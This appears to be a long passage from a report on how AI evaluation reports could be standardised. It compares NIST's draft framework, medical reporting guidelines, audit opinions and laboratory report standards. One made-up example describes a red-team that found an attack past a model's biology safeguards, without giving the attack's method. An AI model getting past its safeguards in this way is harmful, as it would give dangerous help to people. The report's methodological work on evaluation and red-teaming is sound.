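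The playbook may have some influence on future templates. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents it as part of the company's work on standards. OpenAI has also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards and other frameworks into modular assessment criteria.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft

NIST went further towards flexibility in its August 2026 draft of the TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building an assessment around their own objectives, rather than a list of tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests".

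*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the framework's four stages. The organisation first states and organises its objectives, then designs and builds the assessment, applies it and measures the results, and finally synthesises and critically examines them. The assessment puts a system through what NIST calls "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

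A hospital and a bank could both follow this method and share no tests. That's reasonable if each only wants to know whether its own system works. But it doesn't help an outsider compare the two systems, and a third-party evaluator often writes for readers whose objectives it doesn't know. The framework also can't replace a report template, because it is a methods standard.

NIST has practical reasons for avoiding more detail. In its 2025 outline for a broader testing standard, it said methods were changing too quickly for specific prescriptions. In response, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) stressed the need for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. The Forum's members develop such systems, so they have an interest in what that guidance says, but the comment also shows that a very flexible framework leaves some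 users wanting more detail.

Marks, a risk consultant, likes the flexibility and expects pressure to remove it. He also highlights the draft's use of Goodhart's law, which says a measure can stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Before relying on an assessment, he would want to know what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it didn't test. Red-teamers, auditors and people running benchmarks could all answer these questions. The answers wouldn't make their results comparable, but readers could at least tell whether an evaluation addressed the question they cared about.

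### The same eight fields for two evaluations

A made-up example shows how a benchmark form works for another kind of evaluation. One evaluator gives a model 200 multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. Another asks two experts to look for ways past the same model's biology safeguards. Both fill in the same eight fields:

| Field | Biology benchmark | Safeguard red-team | Does the field work for both? |
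|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure knowledge of laboratory methods | Find out whether skilled attackers can get harmful help | Carries over |
| System tested | March version, safeguards off | March version, public safeguards on | Carries over |
| Limitations | Choosing an answer is easier than laboratory work | Two testers, working only in English | Carries over |
| Number of items | 200 questions | 25 harmful requests | Needs a new definition |
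| Effort | One attempt per question | 80 hours of expert time | Needs a new definition |
| Main result | 71% correct | One attack, found after 31 hours, worked on 22 requests | Needs a new definition |
| Margin of error | About 6 points either way | None | Empty |
| Human comparison | Experts scored 62% | None | Empty |

The three text fields carry over, but the numeric fields need new definitions. More questions would make the benchmark's measurement of the model's knowledge more precise, whereas testing the attack on more harmful requests would show how widely it works but reveal almost nothing about how hard it was to find. "Effort" means the model's attempts in the benchmark and the attackers' work in the red-team.

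The main results are the easiest to confuse. A database could list the attack's 88% success rate (22 of 25 requests) next to the benchmark's 71%, even though a higher attack rate means the model's safeguards are weaker and a higher benchmark score means it knows more.

The red team could also fill in the margin-of-error field. For 22 successes out of 25, the usual methods give an interval of about 70% to 96% if the requests are a random sample of similar ones, but that interval applies only to this particular attack. Readers are more likely to want to know how quickly another team would find a working attack. A single search can't provide a margin of error for that, so leaving the field empty would be more honest than reporting the interval for this attack. The AI Security Institute noted that its own red-teamers usually tested each scenario only once.

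The form also has no fields for the testers' skill or their stopping rule. The experts may have spent years attacking this company's models, or they may have been new to the work. They may have spent the 49 hours after their discovery looking for other attacks and finding none, or testing the one they had. Readers would need to know how experienced the testers were and how they used those hours to judge whether 31 hours was reassuring.

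## A common core with extensions in medical research reporting

Medical researchers have a similar problem. One trial may compare two pills in 200 patients, another may assign whole villages to a vaccination campaign, and a third may test software that reads X-rays. Readers need some of the same details about all of them, such as who took part, but each trial also has details that don't apply to the others. Medical researchers usually use a short checklist for each main type of study, plus extensions for its variants. An extension works like a module in an AI template, adding items that apply only to some reports.

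### CONSORT

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is the checklist for reporting randomised trials, in which chance decides which participants get which treatment. It dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram of how many participants entered, left and completed the trial.

An AI evaluator would recognise many of CONSORT's items. Authors have to report the funders' role, important changes after the trial began, any rules for stopping early, and how many participants they included in each analysis. CONSORT fixes the items and much of their meaning, but authors can put the information anywhere in the article and word it as they like, within the journal's style. It doesn't prescribe how to conduct a trial or grade the trial's quality, so authors can follow it fully when they report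 a poor one.

The core covers all randomised trials but focuses on the most common design, in which two groups run in parallel. Hopewell and colleagues list 19 extensions. Eleven are for other designs, such as trials that randomise whole hospitals or villages, and trials in which each patient tries both treatments. The other eight are for particular kinds of treatment, data or reporting, such as outcomes that patients report themselves.

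The 2025 revision added seven items, rewrote three and deleted one. It also moved parts of some extensions into the core. The extension on harms, for example, had items that apply to every trial, so all authors must now explain how they defined and assessed harms. The division between core and extensions can therefore change as people learn which items are generally useful.

### CONSORT-AI

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) extends the 2010 version of CONSORT to cover trials of treatments or tests that rely on AI, such as software that detects polyps during a colonoscopy. It adds 14 items to the original 25. Three are "elaborations", which explain how an existing item applies to AI, and 11 are "extensions", which cover something the core did not.

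| Core item in CONSORT 2010 | What a trial of an AI system adds |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | The use of AI and the type of model; its intended use |
| Background | The system's place in patients' care, and its users |
| Eligibility | Separate criteria for participants and for the data the system receives |
| Setting | How each site installed the system, including any special equipment |
| Treatments compared | The version; the source of the data; the handling of poor data; the users' role and expertise; the output; its effect on decisions |
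| Harms | An analysis of the system's errors, or a reason for not having one |
| Funding | Whether and how others can get access to the system or its code |

The core eligibility item covers patients, and the extension adds their scans. This matters because a patient might meet every condition for joining a trial but have a CT scan too poor for the software to use. If the researchers excluded such scans without saying so, readers would expect the software to work on images it was never tested on.

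Liu and colleagues had few examples to work from. Their search of a US trial registry in May 2019 found 316 trials of AI systems, of which only seven had published results. They drew up 29 candidate items and surveyed experts in two rounds, with 103 responses in the first. The experts rated these items and proposed 12 more. At a two-day meeting, 31 people discussed all 41 items, each of which needed 80% of the votes to be included. The item on poor-quality data got 77% at first and 97% after the group reworded it, so an apparent disagreement about whether to require something may be about how to phrase it.

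The group decided to leave out systems that keep learning after their release, because there were no tangible examples in healthcare yet.

### TRIPOD-LLM and the EQUATOR catalogue

The EQUATOR Network, an international group that promotes complete reporting of health research, keeps a catalogue of these guidelines. An entry can link a specialised guideline to the general one it extends, or a general guideline to its extensions. For example, the entry for TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for studies of large language models, links to TRIPOD+AI, which it extends. EQUATOR also registers guidelines that are still in development, so other groups can see that someone is already working on a subject.

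TRIPOD is a family of guidelines for studies of models that predict a patient's diagnosis or prognosis. It uses codes within one list to cover variants, rather than a separate document for each. The original 22-item checklist, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (2015), marked each item D for studies that develop a model, V for studies that validate one, or both.

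Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, took this much further. Their checklist codes items by four research designs, such as building a model or evaluating an existing one, and by nine tasks, such as summarising or translating text. By their count, it has the following structure:

| | Main items | Subitems |
|---|---|---|
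| For every study | 14 | 32 |
| For particular designs or tasks only | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 19 | 50 |

A team evaluating how well an existing model summarises hospital records would have to report the model's version, its prompts and settings, and any processing of the records beforehand. It could skip the items on the model's architecture and training, which apply only to people who build models or study new methods. Authors enter their study design and task on a website, which shows only those of the 50 subitems that apply and produces a PDF that they can submit to a journal.

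Someone still has to assign the codes, and some choices would not suit AI evaluators. The items on registering a study and giving access to its protocol apply only to evaluations in healthcare settings, so the team in this example could leave them out. Evaluators worried about selective reporting might prefer both items in the core.

The codes also can't help with studies the designers didn't plan for. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested AI agents that search the medical literature and answer questions about treatments, with a second language model as the grader. Gumus reported the work under TRIPOD-LLM and CHART, a guideline for chatbot studies. But TRIPOD-LLM's checklist has no dedicated item for agent harnesses or automated graders. When the agents couldn't see the review that contained the answer, their ranking depended on how many messages the harness allowed. Switching graders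 also changed the ranking, mostly because the two graders disagreed about when a cited source was irrelevant. An author could therefore complete every TRIPOD-LLM item and still leave out some of the details that determined which agent ranked first.

### Do the guidelines improve reports?

The evidence most favourable to CONSORT comes from comparing journals. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane systematic review of 50 evaluations, which covered 16,604 trials. The main comparison, between journals that did and did not endorse CONSORT, used 29 of the evaluations and 27 measures of completeness.

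Reports in the endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers used. The largest of those five was for allocation concealment, which means hiding upcoming assignments from the staff who enrol patients. Reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61), but they were no better at describing the treatments.

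None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment. The journals that endorsed CONSORT may already have had stricter editors, which would make the checklist look more effective than it was. But a journal counted as an endorser even if it only recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, so the comparison could understate what strict enforcement would achieve. Four of the five authors disclosed that they were CONSORT leaders or staff. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* reports that a later review of nine other guidelines was inconclusive about whether endorsement helps.

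A randomised trial called IICARus produced a much clearer and more disappointing result for one policy. It tested whether asking authors to complete a checklist improved compliance with the ARRIVE guidelines, which many journals endorse for reporting experiments on live animals. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2015. For half of them, the journal asked the authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist and state where the manuscript covered each item. The rest went through the usual process. Neither the authors nor the peer reviewers knew about the experiment.

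The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and two trained reviewers independently checked each one against 38 subitems. No manuscript met all 38. The median manuscript met 39.5% of the relevant subitems in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group. The checklist group did significantly better on only one subitem, describing how the researchers housed and fed the animals, which 74% of its manuscripts met, compared with 52% in the other group. This information is useful, but readers probably need it less than an explanation of the sample-size calculation, which fewer than 8% of manuscripts in either group gave.

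The journal never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Hair and colleagues contrast this with the Nature group's journals, where reporting improved after editors introduced a mandatory checklist and were heavily involved in applying it. The studies of the Nature journals compared papers from before and after the change, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, the contrast suggests that authors improve their reporting more when an editor checks it than when they only have to complete a form.

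*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which journals emailed peer reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items. One experiment covered trial results and the other covered trial protocols, the plans that researchers write beforehand.

Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most relevant to AI evaluators, reported in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*. They gave one group of authors a Word template early in the writing process. It listed the guideline's items under the usual headings of a research article and linked to good examples. The comparison group got only a recommendation of which guideline to use.

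| What the researchers tried | Reports assessed | Items reported, with and without it | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding reviewers of trial results | 243 | 69.3% and 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Reminding reviewers of trial protocols | 178 | 46.1% and 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Giving authors a template | 37 | 57% and 50% | 6.9 (−4.6 to 18.4) |

The reminders had little or no effect. The template trial is harder to interpret, because 130 authors joined but only 37 sent in a manuscript. Its interval includes both no benefit and a worthwhile benefit of 18 points. Struthers and colleagues also describe two earlier trials of online aids based on CONSORT. One aid improved reporting by students who wrote parts of a trial report during a supervised session. The other, which 46 journals offered to authors after submission, made no clear difference.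 Timing may explain some of the difference between these results, since an author who gets a checklist after finishing the paper can only fix gaps in it.

Researchers sometimes report well without consulting CONSORT-AI. The review *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* (2024) found 65 trials published after the guideline came out. The median trial met 90% of the guideline, although only ten trials mentioned using it. Trials often omitted some of the items that CONSORT-AI had added, such as the algorithm version and access to the code. High average compliance can therefore hide poor reporting of the details the extension was written to cover.

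### What the system costs

Each new kind of study creates a case for another guideline. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (2025), the protocol for a guideline called COREQ+LLM, argues that TRIPOD-LLM and CONSORT-AI don't address the use of language models in qualitative research, such as studies based on interviews. That's true, but another guideline gives authors one more document to find. Many authors struggled to identify the right guideline, so EQUATOR's UK centre built a website to help them choose.

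Some studies also need several guidelines. Researchers who randomise hospitals to use an AI tool and ask patients about their symptoms would need the CONSORT core and its extensions for AI, cluster trials and patient-reported outcomes. Hopewell and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ghosn, Boutron and Ravaud, which found that the extensions covered most types of trial but could mean a lot of work for authors. Struthers and colleagues planned to combine guidelines in their templates but gave up, partly because the results were "too long and unwieldy" and partly because of copyright restrictions.

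Revising the core can leave its extensions out of date. CONSORT-AI attaches its error analysis item to item 19, which covered harms in the 2010 list. In the 2025 list, items 15 and 27 cover harms, and item 19 covers who had access to the random allocation sequence. Hopewell and colleagues plan to align the extensions with the new core and advise authors to use the existing versions until then. An author reporting an AI trial therefore has to match the two lists by hand.

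Authors may also claim to have reported things they left out. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 papers from 2018. In 18 of them, authors claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none of the 18 came close to full compliance. Three included a completed checklist, but the checklists didn't match the papers. Some authors had marked information about the animals' health or welfare as "not relevant". Three checklists are too few to estimate how common this is. In IICARus, 301 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group came with a completed form, yet the typical manuscript still omitted or incompletely reported most of the 38 subitems.

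Even careful readers can disagree about whether a report meets an item. The IICARus reviewers agreed on at least 80% of the questions for about seven in ten manuscripts. They agreed slightly less often than chance would predict on whether a manuscript specified the unit of analysis. Hair and colleagues recommend refining the guidelines' content and generally including fewer items.

Checking takes time too. In IICARus, requesting a checklist raised the median time to assign a manuscript to an academic editor from 9 days to 13, even though nobody read the completed forms.

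Agreeing on a guideline takes much longer:

- CONSORT-AI took about 16 months from its registration with EQUATOR to publication.
- TRIPOD-LLM took about eight months, because its designers used an expedited version of the usual expert surveys. They acknowledge that this may have limited the range of opinions and the degree of consensus.
- The CONSORT revision took more than five years from the first joint planning meeting in January 2020. The experts met to discuss the items in March 2023, and publication followed two years later.

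Gallifant and colleagues made TRIPOD-LLM a "living" guideline to help it keep pace with the field. They planned for a panel to meet every three months, review public comments and new research, and then change, merge, split or retire items. The panel can also call an extra review if something unexpected happens. Authors have to state which version they used because the items may differ between versions.

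### What AI evaluators could borrow

The distinction between elaborations and extensions would help with some fields that don't carry over from benchmarks to red-teaming. "Effort" could be a core item, with an elaboration defining it as attempts per question in a benchmark and as hours of expert work in a safeguard test. The testers' rule for when to stop has no equivalent in most benchmarks, so it would belong in the red-teaming module.

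TRIPOD-LLM's codes are probably a better model than CONSORT's separate documents for evaluations that combine several methods. An evaluator who tested an agent and also interviewed the developer's staff could select both methods on a website and get one list without duplicates. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or whoever maintained the list, could revise one module without renumbering the rest and, as CONSORT has done, move an item into the core once most kinds of evaluation turned out to need it.

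Enforcement would be much harder to copy. A medical journal can refuse to publish a trial until the authors supply the missing items, whereas an AI evaluator can publish a report on its own website. Journals make less use of this power than they could. More than 600 endorse CONSORT, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, but endorsing it may mean only recommending it. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* found that six of 43 journals required authors to follow it.

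Someone else would need to check AI evaluators' reports. A government that pays for an evaluation could withhold the final payment until the report was complete, and the public repository planned in the Paris Declaration could reject reports that lack the core items. Without such checks, the IICARus result is a reasonable guide to what a voluntary template would achieve.

Clinical trials also have far more in common with each other than AI evaluations do. Every randomised trial has participants, a method of assigning them to groups, and outcomes, so CONSORT can have 30 core items that nearly all authors can complete. A core for AI evaluations would have to be shorter, with more of the items in modules. Even in TRIPOD-LLM, which covers only healthcare studies of language models, more than a third of the subitems apply only to particular designs or tasks.

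Human uplift studies are the exception, because a study that randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI system is a randomised trial. Its authors could use most of CONSORT as it stands. The item on other care patients received during a trial would become an item on other tools participants used. The item on how many participants each analysis included would help readers spot a study that had counted every task as an independent result. A module for uplift studies could therefore start from CONSORT. A company-level audit has no treatment or comparison group, so little of CONSORT would apply beyond the items on funding, conflicts of interest, changes of plan and limitations.

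## Fixed and free parts in audit, laboratory and security reports

AI evaluators often test a product for the company that makes it, which makes them more like financial auditors, testing laboratories and security assessors than medical researchers. Auditors, laboratories and assessors are all paid to report on someone else's work, for readers outside the company who rely on what they write, and they can usually be penalized for leaving out a required item. These fields differ a lot in how much of a report is fixed and how much is free text.

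### The audit opinion

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside audit firm checks them. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the statements fairly present the company's finances in all material respects, under the accounting rules the company follows. An error is material if it's important enough to affect readers' decisions.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 3101*, its standard for reports with a clean opinion, prescribes the title, the first two section headings and the statements under each. It includes a model report in which the auditor fills in little more than names, dates and the accounting rules that apply. The auditor must also state the year it began auditing the company.

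Auditors can give only four opinions. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the three that aren't clean.

| Opinion | Meaning | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified ("clean") | The statements are fair | The auditor had enough evidence and found no material error left in them |
| Qualified | The statements are fair except for one or more stated matters | A material error, or missing evidence about part of the accounts |
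| Adverse | The statements aren't fair | Errors too serious for a qualified opinion |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | Too little evidence, for example because the company restricted the audit |

The PCAOB prescribes some of the wording in audit reports. A qualified opinion should contain "except" or "exception" and may not use "subject to", which the PCAOB considers too weak. The auditor must also explain the reasons for the qualification immediately after the opinion. If the company imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

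AI evaluators could adopt something like the disclaimer, such as a standard "no opinion" label. A database could then record Apollo Research's decision not to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 without making it look like a pass. When Anthropic dropped a planned check from METR's audit, the rule on restrictions would have required METR to decide whether it still had enough evidence for each conclusion.

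Set wording makes audit opinions easy to compare, but they rarely differ. In *Snapshot 1*, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined 396 reports from 2021 on large and medium-sized listed companies. Every opinion was clean, and only 2% of the reports warned of a material uncertainty about whether the company could stay in business. Before publishing its accounts, a company can correct errors that the auditor finds, so a clean opinion may follow an audit that found many errors.

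### Key audit matters

The standard audit report had barely changed in format since the 1940s, according to McCombs School of Business' *Are Auditors' Reports Informative?* (2015), and investors tended to see it as boilerplate. Criticism grew after the 2008 financial crisis, when auditors had given clean opinions to companies that later went bankrupt. Regulators kept the fixed opinion but added a section that auditors write for each company. The UK introduced this section in 2013. An international standard added it for financial years ending from December 2016 onward, and the United States introduced it in 2019, starting with its largest listed companies.

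*International Standard on Auditing 701*, issued by the international board that writes auditing standards (the IAASB), calls the contents of this section of the audit report key audit matters. These are the matters the auditor considers most significant in that year's audit, chosen from those it discussed with the company's board. For each one, the auditor explains why it was significant and how the audit dealt with it, and points to any related disclosure in the accounts.

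The American equivalent is the critical audit matter. It must relate to a material part of the accounts and have involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment by the auditor. The PCAOB prescribes the heading and the introductory paragraph. Auditors choose the matters and describe them in their own words, but they can't give a separate opinion on any one matter.

Goodwill is a common example. If a retailer pays £500 million for a rival whose identifiable assets are worth £300 million after debts, it records the other £200 million as goodwill. If the rival later turns out to be worth less, the retailer must reduce that figure, and accountants call the reduction an impairment. The decision depends on the managers' sales forecasts, so an auditor might explain how it tested those forecasts and how sensitive the value is to them.

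The IAASB expected auditors to reuse stock phrases. It advises them to relate each matter to the company's specific circumstances, so that descriptions don't become "overly standardized and less useful over time". It also discourages long lists, because readers wouldn't know which ones to focus on if a report listed 20 matters as the most significant.

### Whether the free section informs investors

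Studies of share prices mostly suggest that investors learn little from the new section. Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) found that UK prices did not react significantly to it. *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* (Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, 2022) tested three explanations. It found no sign of a delayed reaction, and the risks auditors disclosed were relevant to the companies' value. The best-fitting explanation was that investors already knew about the risks, often from earlier earnings announcements or annual reports. The sample was large enough to detect a price change of about 0.19% for each additional risk, so the study probably didn't miss a large effect.

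American results are similar. The American Accounting Association's *Unveiling the Impact of the U.S. Critical Audit Matter Disclosure Requirement* summarises a 2023 study by Burke and colleagues, which found that the disclosures gave the market no additional information but that companies changed the footnotes to their accounts. The PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022) also found no response from investors on average. About a quarter of the audit partners surveyed said the company had changed its own disclosures because of what the auditor was going to write. An AI developer might likewise use its own model report to explain a weakness that it knows an outside evaluator will describe.

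Investors are more positive. CFO Brew's *Investors are swayed by critical audit matters, survey finds* (2024) reports that more than 90 of 100 institutional investors said the disclosures affected their decisions. The Center for Audit Quality, which ran the survey, represents the audit industry. In the PCAOB's survey of 53 investors, 57% had seen a critical audit matter. Of those who had read them, 80% used them to identify a company's risks. Fewer than half of the respondents thought they were easy to understand or tailored to the audit.

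The best evidence that the text contains useful information comes from a prediction test in *The informational content of key audit matters* (Küster, Steindl and Göttsche, 2025). Using 6,277 yearly observations of European companies from 2016 to 2021, the researchers trained a language model to predict from the auditor's text on goodwill whether a company would record an impairment in the next period. On companies left out of its training data, the model beat random guessing by 32.7 percentage points. The text also added about 8% to the predictive power of a model that already used the company's own disclosures and financial data.

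Küster and colleagues then altered the text to see which parts mattered. Removing the numbers reduced the predictive power by up to 6%, but shuffling the words reduced it by 23%. Much of the information was in the auditors' explanations of how they and the managers had exercised judgment, which a template with only numeric fields would have left out.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the price studies, because a text can contain real information that investors already have. Küster and colleagues found a significant short-term price reaction only for smaller companies, which fewer analysts tend to follow. Readers of AI evaluations are probably in a similar position to investors in those companies, because they often have few other sources on how a model behaves. They may therefore learn more from a free section than a shareholder in a large bank learns from the average audit report.

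### How the free section turned into boilerplate

An early FRC review, summarised in the CFA Institute's *Oregon Ducks Football Uniforms* (2016), found that UK auditors had continued to move away from generic language. The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. *Back to where it started?* (2024) analysed the text of UK reports and found that, over time, they became more similar to the previous year's report and to those of similar companies, and used more stock phrases. Audit firms had apparently developed standard blocks of text for the section. Earlier research had found a benefit from precise disclosures, but this benefit was weaker the more similar the disclosures were.

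The FRC measured boilerplate in its 396 reports by calculating how much of each one consisted of common four-word phrases. Reports on banks averaged 0.45, while those on financial services companies, many of them investment funds, averaged 0.65. Longer reports generally scored lower, but none fell much below 0.3, because the auditing standards require some set language. Longer reports also take more time to read. A typical report on one of the UK's 100 largest listed companies was about 7,000 words, and the one on Shell was over 19,000.

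Audit reports can have similar wording because the auditor was lazy or because the companies were alike, and measures of similarity don't show which. Two property funds may both face their main risk in the valuation of buildings, and there are only so many ways to describe that. XBRL International's *Do patterns of similarity in KAMs data reflect ‘boilerplate’ disclosures?* compared roughly 2,800 Japanese texts describing auditors' responses to key audit matters. Machine-readable tags made the texts easy to find and compare, but someone would still have to read them to judge whether the similarity was justified.

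American auditors have also been reporting fewer critical audit matters (CAMs). For the largest companies, the average fell from 1.69 per report in the first year to 1.43 in the third. *Is one CAM per audit report enough?* (Hood, 2026) reports that the overall average was still falling toward one this October. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one CAM, and some auditors may now treat one as the target.

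Auditors may also have had a reason to write less, because investors may take a longer disclosure as a sign of risk. CFO Dive describes a study which found that auditors cut the disclosures back significantly in the second year, after evidence emerged that investors read them this way. *Critical Audit Matters* (2022) studied the first American disclosures, from July 2019 to May 2020, and found that companies with more extensive ones had more volatile share prices. That link could have other causes, since complicated companies probably have both longer disclosures and more volatile shares, and the period includes the start of the pandemic.

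Still, AI evaluators could face the same incentive. If limitations are free text, an evaluator who describes six may look less competent than one who describes only one, even if their work was identical. A template could reduce this problem by having every evaluator address the same few limitations, such as whether the model seemed to recognise the test, before adding any of their own.

### Changing the mixture

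Regulators are still adjusting what auditors have to include. American auditors must describe how they dealt with a critical audit matter, but they don't have to say what they found, because the PCAOB lets them choose among describing their approach, their procedures, the outcome and their main observations. Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters* that a group of investors advising the PCAOB complained that auditors rarely give their findings. The group preferred British reports. In one, PwC concluded that Rolls-Royce's estimates for its long-term contracts were materially appropriate. If a standard makes the most useful item optional, many report writers will leave it out.

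In June 2026, the FRC (2026) announced revised standards and said that reports were "often filled with boilerplate language". Auditors can link to a standard description of their responsibilities on the FRC's website instead of reprinting it. They will also have to give their key observations on each key audit matter where these are relevant to readers. According to the FRC's *Enhanced Auditor Reporting* (2026), 17 of the 20 respondents who took a position on mandatory observations supported them. Some respondents worried that auditors would fill the space with statements that they had nothing to observe, so the final version lets auditors omit irrelevant observations.

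The FRC also dropped guidance suggesting that auditors explain why they had not relied on a company's internal controls (its procedures for preventing errors and fraud), partly because the explanations could have become boilerplate. *Revised auditor reporting standards* (2026), by the British accountants' body ICAEW, quotes an auditor's concern that readers may think auditors have checked the controls more thoroughly than they have. It also notes that the FRC's changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it's too early to know whether they work.

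The PCAOB has considered similar changes. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard-Setting Priorities for the First Time* describes possible research into why the number of critical audit matters is falling and whether their content should improve. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) recommended against a new project on the subject.

An AI template could copy the FRC's use of a website fairly easily. Evaluators could link to a shared definition of terms such as "pass@10" or "universal jailbreak", which would keep the meaning fixed without adding a page of identical text to every report. They would have to link to a dated version, because later edits to the definition could otherwise change the meaning of old reports.

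### Who enforces audit reporting

US law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited by a firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 such companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. It can fine a firm or bar it from this work. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that inspectors saw audit quality continue to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms.

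Inspectors can easily check whether an auditor used the right heading, but it is much harder to judge whether a description is specific enough. Some firms therefore have people outside the audit team read drafts. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* describes these readers as checking for completeness, accuracy and boilerplate. Small AI evaluators could review each other's drafts in the same way, subject to confidentiality.

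The free section doesn't take much time once a firm has a system for it. Audit partners told the PCAOB that it took between 1% and 2% of total audit hours. Setting up the system took more work, an average of 26,300 hours for each of the four largest firms and 700 for the ten smaller firms surveyed, not including training. Even 700 hours would be a lot for a nonprofit with a dozen staff.

### Laboratory reports

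ISO/IEC 17025 is the main international standard for laboratory work such as measuring the lead in drinking water, testing whether a helmet breaks, or checking another company's scales. Clause 7.8, which covers reports, is structured much like the core and modules that an AI template might have.

| Type of report | Required information |
|---|---|
| All reports | 16 items, including the laboratory, the customer, the method and any departures from it, the item tested, the dates, the results with their units, and who authorised the report |
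| Tests | Where readers need them to interpret the result: test conditions, measurement uncertainty, whether the item met a specification, and the laboratory's opinions |
| Calibrations | Measurement uncertainty, conditions, how the measurements trace back to recognised standards, and any results from before and after an adjustment |
| Sampling | Where readers need them to interpret the result: the date and place, the material sampled, the plan and method, the conditions, and information for calculating uncertainty |

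Laboratories can choose their own layout and wording, and can omit a common item if they have a valid reason. Several of the 16 items would suit AI evaluators almost unchanged. For example, a laboratory must state that its results relate only to the items it tested. An AI evaluator could similarly state that a result applies only to the March version of a model. Laboratories must also identify data that the customer supplied, and add a disclaimer if it could affect the validity of the results. METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, and labeling those scores in this way would help readers see which findings depended on them.

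The standard also allows simplified reports if the customer agrees. For example, a water company that sends samples every morning may want only the lead concentrations. The laboratory can leave out the rest but must keep it readily available.

This works well when the customer is the main reader. It would be risky for AI evaluations, because the customer is often the developer, who could agree to leave out items that the public and officials need from the report. An AI template might therefore allow simplified private reports but require all the core items in anything the evaluator publishes.

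### Reporting a pass or a fail

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories that report whether an item meets a limit to document and apply a decision rule, which sets out how they take uncertainty into account. They must also state the rule in the report, unless the specification already contains it.

Suppose the limit for a contaminant is 10 milligrams per kilogram, and a laboratory measures 9.6 with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6. One possible rule passes any sample that measures below 10, including this one. A stricter rule requires the result plus its margin of error to be below the limit. Here that sum is about 10.2, so the sample doesn't pass.

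The margin of 0.6 is about two standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.3. The limit of 10 is therefore (10 − 9.6)/0.3 ≈ 1.33 standard errors above the result of 9.6. If the errors are normally distributed and the laboratory knows nothing else about the sample, the true value has about a 9% chance of exceeding the limit. A buyer of garden soil might accept that risk, but a hospital might not.

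AI evaluators face the same choice when they compare a score with a danger threshold. In STREAM's hypothetical example, a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. If a model gets 58 of 100 questions right, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 5 points. An evaluator who looks only at the score would put the model below the threshold, but one who requires 95% confidence would not, because the upper limit of a one-sided interval is about 66%. A template could let evaluators choose the rule but require them to state it, preferably before they see the score.

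### What laboratory results have in common

Readers can compare two laboratories' results fairly directly if both used the same method on the same kind of sample and reported the uncertainty. If the methods differ, the figures may not be comparable even when they are in the same units. The report identifies the method, so readers can check whether it was the same.

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the UK, inspect laboratories and accredit them for particular tests. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't use that accreditation for helmet tests. The law doesn't always require accreditation, but many regulators and buyers won't accept results without it. Most accreditation bodies recognise each other's decisions through international agreements, so a buyer in one country can often accept a report from another.

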